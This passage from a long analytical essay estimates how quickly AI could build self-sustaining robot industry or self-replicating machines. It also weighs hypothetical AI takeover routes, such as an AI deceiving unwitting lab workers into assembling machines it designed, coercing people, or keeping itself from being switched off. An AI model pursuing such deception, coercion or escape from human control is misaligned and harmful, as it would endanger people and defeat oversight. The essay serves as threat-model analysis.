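*g* = *a* × e^(−gτ).

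A six-month delay lengthens an industry's doubling time from 12 months to about 16. If better technology made its machines ten times as productive, the industry would double every 1.2 months without the delay, but every 3.7 months with it. The tenfold improvement would therefore make growth only about four times as fast, and further improvements would help even less unless they also shortened the delay.

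Binder still thinks that methods people have already used could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An economy without human workers needs no offices or driver's cabs. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again if labor cost almost nothing. For example, a steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel.

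These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the present one lacks. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output and would need to make up about 17%. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after the arrival of AI that could do all human work, and another two years to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. At first, physical goods would get more expensive because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

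Averages over whole industries can also hide one slow component. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought it might be very hard to double production of the most advanced chips every year, however much people spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that starting more factories early can make up for long building times, but he acknowledged that he had not looked into it in detail. Another reader suggested that the problem might be limited to the machines that print the finest chips, and that older kinds would be much easier to scale up.

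A component's share of total cost is a good guide to the effort needed to expand production over many years, but not to what will delay production next year. In 2021 carmakers worldwide had to cut production by millions of vehicles because they could not get enough chips, which made up a small part of the price of each car.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Some forecasters expect doubling times to shrink as AI gains experience. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robot factories double about once a year. The third stage is microscopic machines that might copy themselves in days or weeks.

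Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the acceleration on experience curves, which show how costs fall as total production rises. They estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million then takes less than six years, compared with 13 if every doubling took a year. It takes two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling in the number of robots, and about eight if it doubles after every five.

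By the end of the six-year case, the stock of robots doubles about every three weeks, far less time than it takes to build a factory. The experience curves come from industries that grew slowly enough that construction time mattered little. Construction delays would presumably stop the acceleration long before that point, unless the machines became small or simple enough not to need large factories.

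One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objected that energy also limits how fast machines can multiply. A solar-powered factory cannot copy itself faster than its panels can supply the energy to make another factory and its panels. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it. A stock of such panels could double sooner than that, because each new panel adds to the energy supply, but not in less than about a week, even if energy were the only limit.

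The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how low this limit could go. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. With help from the AI model Claude, Binder designed a system that has to last only one year. Its panels are thin films of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, under a light protective layer. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

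That alone would allow a doubling time of about a week. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises it to 13 days, and counting the time it takes to process materials and build those factories raises it to 16. If materials also spend up to 12 days in transit at every step, the doubling times for Binder's designs still range from about ten days to a month.

This calculation concerns power supply and assumes that robots are already abundant. The design depends on perovskite panels that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out after a few doublings of the world's present power use, though iodine is available from seawater and other designs might do without caesium. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but robots, vehicles and chips might not, because their supply chains are much longer. In his model of the economy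 with present methods, making energy free shortens the fastest possible doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Claims that an AI economy could double in weeks therefore need an equally good design for a fast chip industry, which Binder has not attempted.

The ultimate physical limits on growth are much further away. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could support about 300,000 times as much computing hardware as AI uses now. That is about 18 doublings, so a shortage of sunlight would not stop growth from 10,000 robots to 100 million.

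### Wartime factories as a guide

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional story in which a superintelligent AI starts to build a robot economy in early 2028. Governments set up special zones without the usual regulations. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the story, planners expect a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

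Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that robot factories could double in under a year, because a modern car factory probably produces its own weight in cars in less time than that. Weight is a crude measure, since cars are not much use for making more cars, and the machine tools that are useful come from other factories with their own suppliers. Binder's tables include those suppliers and give a similar answer, so a doubling time of about a year is more believable than the car factory argument alone would make it.

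The pace in the story is harder to believe. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944, even with government funding in wartime. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that sceptics expect slow factory building and slow AI progress to hold each other back for decades. He and his colleagues don't expect AI progress to be slow, because they think AI can get more out of the chips it already has. In their story, a superintelligence therefore exists before the building starts. It could avoid many mistakes and much idle time, but it would still have to wait for machine tools to arrive.

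History suggests an intermediate pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* looks at sudden jumps in demand, including those caused by the Second World War and the use of drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. With a similar boost, production of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and production of more established types every 10 to 16 months. New factories take 10 to 12 months to build in China (6 to 9 at best) and two years or more in most Western countries.

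The essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that converted factories might produce a billion humanoids a year within five years. Starting from 10,000 a year, production would have to double every 3.6 months. A commenter found that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War grew tenfold in one to two years and then slowed to about one doubling a year, so the essay's figure requires the fastest wartime pace to continue for five years. Wartime factories had to find and train workers, which an AI with enough robots would not have to do. But those factories could also take machines and materials from an economy many times their size, which gets harder once robot production makes up most of the economy.

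Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody works out how hard particular technologies are to develop. Forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, but then assume that enough capable AIs could invent nearly anything in a year or two. Epoch AI proposes that researchers pick one technology, state exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and estimate how long development would take. It knows of only one public attempt, Binder's work on the solar system.

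Such work can succeed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. But he was calculating what was possible, and could have said much less about when it would happen. Epoch AI also admits that it picked its examples from the successes.

### When more thinking stops helping

Many economists expect AI to speed up growth far less than this. They think that thought and physical work are *complements*, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. If *C* is the amount of cognitive work and *P* the amount of physical work, a simple formula for output is

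Y = (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*)^(−1).

When *C* and *P* are both 1, output is 1. If physical work stays the same, ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited cognitive work, which makes the first term vanish, would only double output to *Y* = 2.

The limit depends on the weights. If cognitive work has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, unlimited thinking multiplies output by 2.5. If the two kinds of work can easily replace each other, a different formula applies and there is no limit. A video call can replace a business trip, for example, but planning can't replace the bricks in a house.

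Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a more elaborate version of this formula and call the levelling-off "intelligence saturation". Better software can help a car factory waste less, for example, but the factory's machines still have a top speed. Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, hoped to turn a disagreement about the future into one about measurable quantities. In their terms, people who expect a mild effect treat thinking and physical work as complements, and those who expect an explosion treat them as substitutes.

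Their evidence for saturation is weaker than their argument for it. They note that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that adding scientists has brought smaller and smaller advances. But human IQs cover a narrow range compared with AI's possible range, and people, unlike AI, can't make a million copies of themselves. Diminishing returns in science could also arise because the easy discoveries have already been made, whether or not laboratories are short of equipment.

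*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same idea to every task in the economy. It treats each task as a link in a chain, so total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if the output of every other task is infinite. This fits part of the historical record. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if Americans had automated no new tasks since 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, 87% of the growth in business productivity since then would not have happened. One weakness is that they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks people had automated and when.

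In their simulation, if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, enough to double the economy about every 28 years. If AI makes the whole economy progress as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, but it means their model allows explosive growth once machines have taken over the last weak links. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones presented a fast scenario in a talk, with growth of 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in a little under six years. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, which would double it in under three years, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

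### Why physical work might grow too

The simple formula lets output at most double because it holds physical work, *P*, at 1. Robots would raise *P*. If cognitive work, *C*, is unlimited, output equals 2*P*, so it doubles whenever physical work does. A hundredfold increase in both *C* and *P* raises output a hundredfold. Complementarity therefore limits how much an AI could achieve with existing machines, but not how fast it could build more.

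*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models machines and instructions as complements, but each machine needs an operator, which can be a person or an AI. Robots count as machines, so a society can accumulate them. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was the bottleneck. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers would grow with investment.

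Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how fast *P* would grow. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots improve much more slowly than software. Binder thinks AI that can do all remote work could also control robots well, so the two abilities would arrive at the same time.

Binder also considers what happens if robots can't do everything. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That is 4.3 doublings, or about four years at one doubling a year. At one task in 100, it is 6.6 doublings. This is a good answer to the claim that a few tasks robots can't do would stop growth from starting, but it assumes that people live near the remaining work, can learn it and are willing to do it. An AI that had turned against people could not count on their willingness.

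Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Someone replied that factories on an alien planet could keep doubling even if the native animals bought nothing. In an economy that people control, spending on things they want would slow growth, as in the last row of Binder's table. An arms race would slow it less, and an AI building for its own purposes might have no reason to stop for lack of buyers.

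### What self-sufficient AI would require

All the fastest estimates assume that machines can do every necessary job, and Cotra has tried to make that condition something people can forecast. Cotra's January 2026 definition of self-sufficient AI requires that the AIs be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely without people.

The AIs would have to repair power lines, cooling equipment and buildings just to keep running. They could make some extra copies of themselves by writing more efficient software for their existing chips. To make more copies after that, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to cope with pollution, shortages and solar storms without help.

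The definition covers equipment as well as ability. An AI might know how to run a power station but not meet the definition because people had never connected it to enough robots. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains quickly once AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years.

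In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later divided the path into three stages. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce something, however little, without people. Tractors have multiplied what farmers can grow, but without farmers they would produce nothing. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as a chess computer gains nothing from a human partner. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could go from there to supremacy in about three years. AI production, the whole chain from mines to data centres, would come later.

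She expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from very little data. The remaining work would then mostly be making enough robots and putting AI in charge of them. The doubling times describe this last step, which could easily take longer than all the research before it.

### Robot numbers and repair

Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. In their debate, he and Cotra agree on more than one would expect from these numbers. Cotra asks him to suppose that everyone agreed robots' bodies were as good as people's, and that robot production doubled each year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee agrees that the trend would then be fairly predictable.

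His estimate of how long it would take for humanoids to spread also resembles Binder's. Going from 10,000 to 100 million robots in 10 to 20 years means doubling every 9 to 18 months. They mostly disagree about when that period begins. Cotra thinks companies may already be making usable robot bodies that lack good enough software. Lee thinks nobody has built a suitable prototype, and his median leaves some 30 or 40 years for that and other delays.

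Lee also thinks production figures matter less if robots break down quickly. Suppose a stock of robots can build enough new ones to double every year, ignoring breakdowns. If the robots last ten years on average, the stock doubles in 14 months. If they last two years, doubling takes about three and a half years, and if they last less than 17 months, the stock shrinks. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. People have a great advantage here because minor injuries, such as a cut finger, heal by themselves.

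Repair can change this result, because a robot with a worn elbow doesn't need replacing if another robot can fit a new motor in ten minutes. Lee says that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down every week. He thinks it would need far more, and that repairs would then take up a large share of the robots' work.

### Work in remote places

Lee expects a large number mainly because the work is so spread out. Someone has to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl under floors to connect cables. Robots might do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine, but if the mine's output is essential, somebody in Chile has to be ready to do the other 1%.

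The number of people needed then depends more on the number of sites than on the hours of work. Keeping one person on call at a site around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours a week. Ten thousand mines, power stations and factories would need more than 40,000 people, even if each person had only a few minutes of work a day. Binder's twentyfold growth assumes that freed workers can fill every remaining job, which is harder when the jobs are thousands of kilometres apart.

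An AI would not have to keep every site open, because it could do without the products that only people use, stockpile rare materials and choose designs that needed fewer of them. But Clara Collier, the moderator, doubts that anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy, since chip-making alone draws on thousands of components. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. She expects one kind of training to cover most physical jobs, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. If she is right, nobody will need to automate each supplier separately. Lee's 1% could still remain, because the jobs left over would be those least like anything in the training.

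### Know-how inside chip factories

Chip-making is Lee's best example of tacit knowledge. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this is not in any textbook. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the supply of those chips depends heavily on what its staff know.

Cotra's claim that companies will train AI on this knowledge depends on whether doing so would be profitable. Lee asks whether a chip factory would run much faster without its staff. He suspects that the routine work is already automated and that people remain mainly to repair machines, which may be the hardest part to learn. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Collier points out that a shortage of trained workers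 has hampered attempts to make chips in the United States. If know-how is what limits expansion, as Lee thinks it may be, companies would have a strong financial reason to record it and train AI on it, although this does not show that they can.

The AIs could also learn by trial and error, but slowly. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so a team that waited for finished chips would get about four rounds of testing a year. Engineers can speed this up a lot by measuring wafers at many stages and trying different settings on different wafers. But a fault that appears only in the finished chip, or after a year of use, would still take that long to find.

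If everyone died, the AIs would not need to make new chips immediately, because existing chips would work for years if something kept the power and cooling running. The AIs would have until those chips wore out to restart production, with less computing power available as more of them failed. But if restarting took decades, as Lee thinks it might for people who had only the machines and textbooks, the existing chips would probably wear out first.

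### People directed by earpiece

Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain. These people would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them what to do. Millions of robots would do most of the work, as in a nearly automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down.

Lee accepts that willing people could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because there are so many scattered jobs, and he hopes they would refuse. Skill is another obstacle. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that instructions may not quickly replace practice.

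Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. To replace 50 million of them one for one, a starting stock of 10,000 robots would have to double about 12 times. She worries more about how far the number of people needed could fall before it reached zero. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might find enough willing ones or force people to help, which would be much harder if it needed tens of millions. The milestone that matters most for some kinds of takeover therefore comes before full self-sufficiency.

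### What each would watch for

Over the next two or three years, Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve, how many humanoids companies make and how well robots handle small surprises. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would push her forecast back. Lee would also watch the number of humanoids, but especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him he was wrong, even if their hands were poor.

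If specialised robots spread quickly while humanoids stay rare, Cotra would still count this as progress, provided machines were taking over more of the work of making chips and electricity. Lee would see it as a sign that simple robots will go on needing people for the last few per cent of the work.

The evidence so far is mixed. Robot software has improved very quickly in 2026, but few humanoids do useful work yet. Nobody has mapped the whole chain from mines to data centres to show which jobs people still do and how many of those jobs could disappear without stopping the AI.

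Even a complete map would cover only one of the paths she considers. She also thinks very capable AI might skip humanoids and instead have people and robots develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She does not think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely.

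## Whether self-replicating technology could replace factories and robots

Small machines that copy themselves would matter because they could start from almost nothing, whereas robots can multiply only once somebody has built mines, chip factories and the first few thousand robots. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and, with enough food and warmth, can divide every 20 minutes. At that rate, one cell would become a tonne of cells in 20 hours, after 60 doublings. Another day of doubling would produce the mass of the Earth, though in reality the food would run out long before then.

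Bacteria copy themselves very quickly from common elements, so fast self-replication is physically possible. But evolution had billions of years to produce them, so their existence doesn't prove that anyone could design a new replicator quickly. Epoch AI considers biological growth rates weak evidence about AI because nobody knows whether the comparison holds. *The Industrial Explosion* relies partly on the same comparison to estimate that microscopic machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

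### Yudkowsky's molecular scenario

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the best-known account of how an AI might exploit this. As in the story that Kelly was answering, an AI designs proteins, orders them from laboratories, and uses the tiny machine they form to build better ones. Yudkowsky's AI gets someone who doesn't know the proteins' purpose to combine them, and the machine then follows the AI's instructions. Yudkowsky imagined the first part taking about a week, which a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience as more than 19,000 years.

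He offered this as one route he could think of, and expected a smarter mind to find a better one. When he restated the scenario in 2022, he called it a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In this version, the final machines were "diamondoid bacteria", made of a diamond-like material, which would run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air.

The version by Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It* is easier to believe. It needs only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, who can report what went wrong and try again, while a stranger following emailed instructions would get one attempt. But every new attempt takes time, so this version gives little support to the idea that the whole process could happen in a week.

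MIRI once asked the public for other ways an AI might gain physical power, preferably without advanced nanotechnology. In the replies to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a sceptic wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI conquers the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any human clerk. The sceptic's point was that by the time a technology is good enough for an AI to use, other people will have it too. The protein-folding program AlphaFold partly supports this, since biologists everywhere now use it. But it also counts against critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold.

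### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The idea of building machines molecule by molecule comes mainly from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "molecular assemblers", devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas.

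Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, an assembler would need several "fingers" to hold all the atoms involved, but the fingers would be made of atoms too, which would make them too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the machine couldn't release an atom on command once it had bonded to a finger.

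The two men continued the argument in letters printed in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule. Enzymes, which carry out reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

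Smalley agreed that tools like enzymes could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water and that biology therefore can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would work dry, using tiny conveyors and positioning arms instead of enzymes. He calculated that they could perform about a million reliable steps per second. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but rarely the intended one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

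Smalley overstated his case about water. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids, and some bacteria grow crystals of magnetite, an iron mineral. But Drexler had calculations and no working device. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, treated Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession, which it was, but only for machines much like living cells.

Something like a cell can copy itself, but it would make roughly what cells make, and an AI needs chips and power cables. Dry machines made of stiff materials might be able to produce those, but nobody has shown that such machines can work. An engineered microbe might still be useful or dangerous, even if it didn't replace any chip factories.

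### Ten months of work on diamond

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by titotal, the physicist who wrote about the falling apple, examines progress toward Drexler's kind of machine. The most serious attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that turns simple fuels such as natural gas into diamond-like products. The group hoped to sell such machines by 2030.

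Almost all of its work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction can't hold anything at this scale, so the tool has to bond to the atoms. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away. In the simulations, the better of two designs pulled the atoms back off the surface four times out of five. The tools also tended to fuse when they touched.

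A later paper reported that the better design worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a copy of the review on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the first paper had left out the atoms' vibrations. Only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had been a critic of the idea. After ten months the team had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface. Without a clear view of the atoms, nobody could tell whether a tool had put one in the right place. The team then moved to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. In 2023 Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

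titotal guessed that machines like Drexler's were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been much too optimistic. In 1995 Drexler was suggesting 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

This history is good evidence that the diamond route was far from working, but weak evidence that it is impossible, because one team worked on it for less than a year. According to a commenter on LessWrong, two or three private companies are still trying.

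### The retreat from diamond

Yudkowsky's scenario and the plan Drexler described in 2003 both start with proteins. Drexler wanted to use self-assembling molecules to build simple machines that work in liquid, then use those to build more precise ones. Moriarty's difficulties don't affect the first stage. titotal doubts that that stage would help much with the next one, because tools would still stick together, and a floppy protein would hold them less steadily than a computer-controlled instrument.

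After the review appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly said "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" drew attention to the fact that nobody knew how to assemble diamond. Covalent bonds are the strong links within molecules, while much weaker forces keep proteins folded. Other defenders said that ordinary bacteria, if heavily engineered, would be dangerous enough.

Commenters on LessWrong debated whether this kind of switch should count against the theory. One imagined a passenger who says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then says it will hit a sandbar instead when an expert finds nothing wrong with the boilers. The commenter argued that the other passengers should then trust the forecast a little less. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and the boilers were only an example of how it might happen. One failed example is little evidence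 against the claim that a superintelligence would find some route, but Yudkowsky had used his example for years because he thought it was well supported, so its failure should reduce confidence somewhat.

The switch also gives up stiffness, which would let Drexler's machines work with atomic precision, as a commenter on titotal's review pointed out. Softer machines would behave more like cells, where parts drift about and steps often fail, so they would need a whole system of repair and recycling and wouldn't necessarily be easier to design.

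### How often AI designs work

Evidence on protein design has moved strongly in Yudkowsky's favour. In the Anthropic trial, 27% of the proteins Claude designed bound to their targets. *SeedProteo* (2025), a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, had success rates of 70 to 80% on two targets. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026), a review, describes proteins that worked without rounds of laboratory feedback. One binds a cancer drug whose structure was in neither of the two main databases.

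These rates call for some caution because they come from only two targets. *ProtDBench* (2026) also warns that a success rate per design doesn't show how varied the successful designs are or how much computing they took. In addition, sticking to a target is one of the simpler things a protein can do.

| What the AI designed | Success in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Proteins for two targets (*SeedProteo*) | 70–80% |
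| Proteins for 15 targets (Claude) | 27% |
| Complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria | 6% |
| Complete genomes of bacteria | No working organism as of March 2026 |

The viruses come from a study in *Science* by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers made 285 of the genomes the AI designed, and 16 produced viruses that could reproduce. Some of these beat the natural virus in direct competition. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* reports that the AI started from the natural virus, and that the researchers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from the relevant training data.

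Here AI did design something that copies itself, but a virus does so only by using the machinery of a living cell, so the AI didn't have to design most of what copying requires. The genome of even a very simple bacterium is about a hundred times as long as the virus's, and it has to encode nearly all of that machinery. "You cannot design life 70%," the synthetic biologist Nico Claassens says in Qazinform's *AI takes a step toward designing synthetic life*, meaning that a genome with a few serious errors doesn't work at all.

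As Cockerill (2026) reports in *For The First Time, Scientists Say They've Built a Synthetic Cell*, a team at the University of Minnesota says it built a cell from scratch and watched it complete a whole life cycle, including reproduction. This makes an artificial replicator much less speculative. But to replace industry, a replicator would also have to find its own materials and make something useful.

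AI can design proteins well partly because it learned from huge archives of natural ones. There is no archive of working diamond machines, so an AI would have to rely much more on simulation to design them. According to titotal, a high-quality simulation of this kind can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

### From parts to a working machine

Manufacturing is the most plausible step, at least for proteins and DNA. No supplier makes parts for Drexler's dry machines, but companies already make proteins and DNA to order. In the Anthropic trial, the making and testing took weeks. Suppliers can also refuse orders. In a commentary on the virus study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws that require companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, instead of relying on voluntary safeguards.

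Getting a whole machine to work the first time is much harder than getting one part to work. Suppose a machine needs 50 new parts, and each has an independent 75% chance of working. The chance that all 50 work is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. For the machine to have an even chance of working, each part would need a 98.6% chance.

An AI could include several versions of each part. With five versions of each, the chance that every part has at least one working version rises to about 95%. But without testing, this works only if the failed versions don't interfere with the working ones, and in a crowded liquid they might well stick to them. Failures also tend to have common causes. All 90 of Claude's designs for one target failed, so five attempts at the same part may be little more likely to succeed than one.

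The parts then have to work together, and people have far less data on how they interact. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that self-replicating machines would need focused physical research involving the best human-run laboratories. That seems right for any AI whose designs are about as reliable as today's. A superintelligence might do much better, but it would have to correctly predict many interactions that nobody has measured.

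Even if the machine works, controlling it is a problem. The AI has to send it instructions and find out what it did, and an unwitting helper with no instruments could report very little. The machine could also drift away from the AI's purposes if it made mistakes in copying its own instructions. This often happens to bacteria engineered to do an extra job, which lose the ability after many generations because cells that stop doing the job grow faster. More accurate copying would reduce the risk, but the AI would have to design that too.

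### Growth outside the laboratory

A replicator that copies itself in 20 minutes in a warm broth may be far slower outdoors. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that microscopic machines are unlikely to both work in a fundamentally different way from life and outperform it. Heat spreads too quickly at that scale for a machine to melt its materials as a 3D printer does. Scarce ingredients also limit replication, since even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron.

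Yudkowsky's imagined machines avoid the shortage by using only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but they would still need energy. Once solar-powered machines begin to shade each other, their growth depends on how much area they cover, not on how fast each one could copy itself. They could still become very numerous, but their number couldn't keep doubling at the early rate indefinitely.

Materials also limit what self-replicating machines could replace. Machines made from those four elements might provide structures, chemicals and perhaps some electronics, but today's AI chips also need silicon and metals. The AI would therefore have to keep the existing factories or redesign its own hardware.

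### Whether human progress is a useful guide

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to titotal in the comments on the 2023 review. He accepted that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce Drexler's machines within our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that they could build some very powerful kind of nanofactory, and a 5% chance for one made of diamond-like material. He also noted that nobody in the nineteenth century could have explained how to build many twentieth-century inventions, although some people correctly expected flying machines.

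Kokotajlo and titotal both thought it at least 95% likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium is possible, but they disagreed about how long it would take to build one. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck for an AI working in secret. If it relied on people in laboratories, it would have to work at their pace, and if it wanted an automated laboratory, people would first have to build one. Kokotajlo replied that people would only carry out the AI's instructions, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation could build the laboratory in a year or two. titotal thought someone in such a nation would probably warn the rest of the world.

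Automated laboratories have improved since then, which weakens titotal's second point for proteins. The improvement helps much less with diamond, where the team couldn't see what it was doing. But Kokotajlo's scenario is also very different from Yudkowsky's, because its AI already commands a nation and its laboratories, and so has a great deal of physical power, before it builds its first replicator.

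Lee makes a similar point about time in his debate with Cotra. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks enough smart AIs would probably find some way to match biology, but that it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work.

### What an estimate would need

Epoch AI's method would make these guesses easier to compare. Forecasters would have to name the technology, since a microbe that makes a drug in a tank is a much easier goal than a machine that lives on air and builds computers. They would also have to state how many copies of the AI there are, how fast the copies think, which laboratories the copies can use and whether the copies have to hide.

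To avoid predicting what a superintelligence would think of, Epoch AI suggests first asking whether a billion AIs that match the best human experts could build a self-replicating machine within a few years. If they could, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they probably couldn't, people could argue about which further ability would make the difference.

Kokotajlo recommends spreading one's guess about the necessary experiments, computing and insight over many powers of ten. Suppose a replicator is possible and needs between 10 and 100,000 successive rounds of testing, with each tenfold range equally likely. At 20 days per round, the recent pace of GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo, a three-year project could complete about 55 rounds and would have an 18% chance of success. At two days per round, the chance would be 43%.

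The range is invented, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Under this assumption, making each round ten times shorter adds 25 percentage points, and so does better reasoning that eliminates nine out of ten rounds. Secrecy would lower the percentage, because an AI that couldn't openly use the best laboratories would complete fewer rounds in the same three years. Kokotajlo agrees that a hidden project would be significantly harder.

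## How much physical capacity a takeover or catastrophe would need

An AI would probably need years to build robot factories or replicators in secret, but only some of the outcomes people fear require them.

To do large-scale damage, such as causing a long blackout or a pandemic, an AI needs one dangerous system and a way to set it off. Lasting power over people takes more, because the AI has to enforce its orders year after year and prevent anyone from switching it off. But the people it rules can keep mining, farming and repairing power lines. To survive human extinction, an AI would need machines to do all of this work. Only that outcome requires self-sufficient AI, which Cotra expects decades earlier than Lee does.

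| Outcome | What the AI must have | What people can still do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale damage | Brief access to something dangerous | All other physical work |
| Lasting power over people | A way to enforce orders, and computers that people can't or won't switch off | Nearly all physical work |
| Human extinction that the AI survives | Machines that can do every essential job | Nothing |

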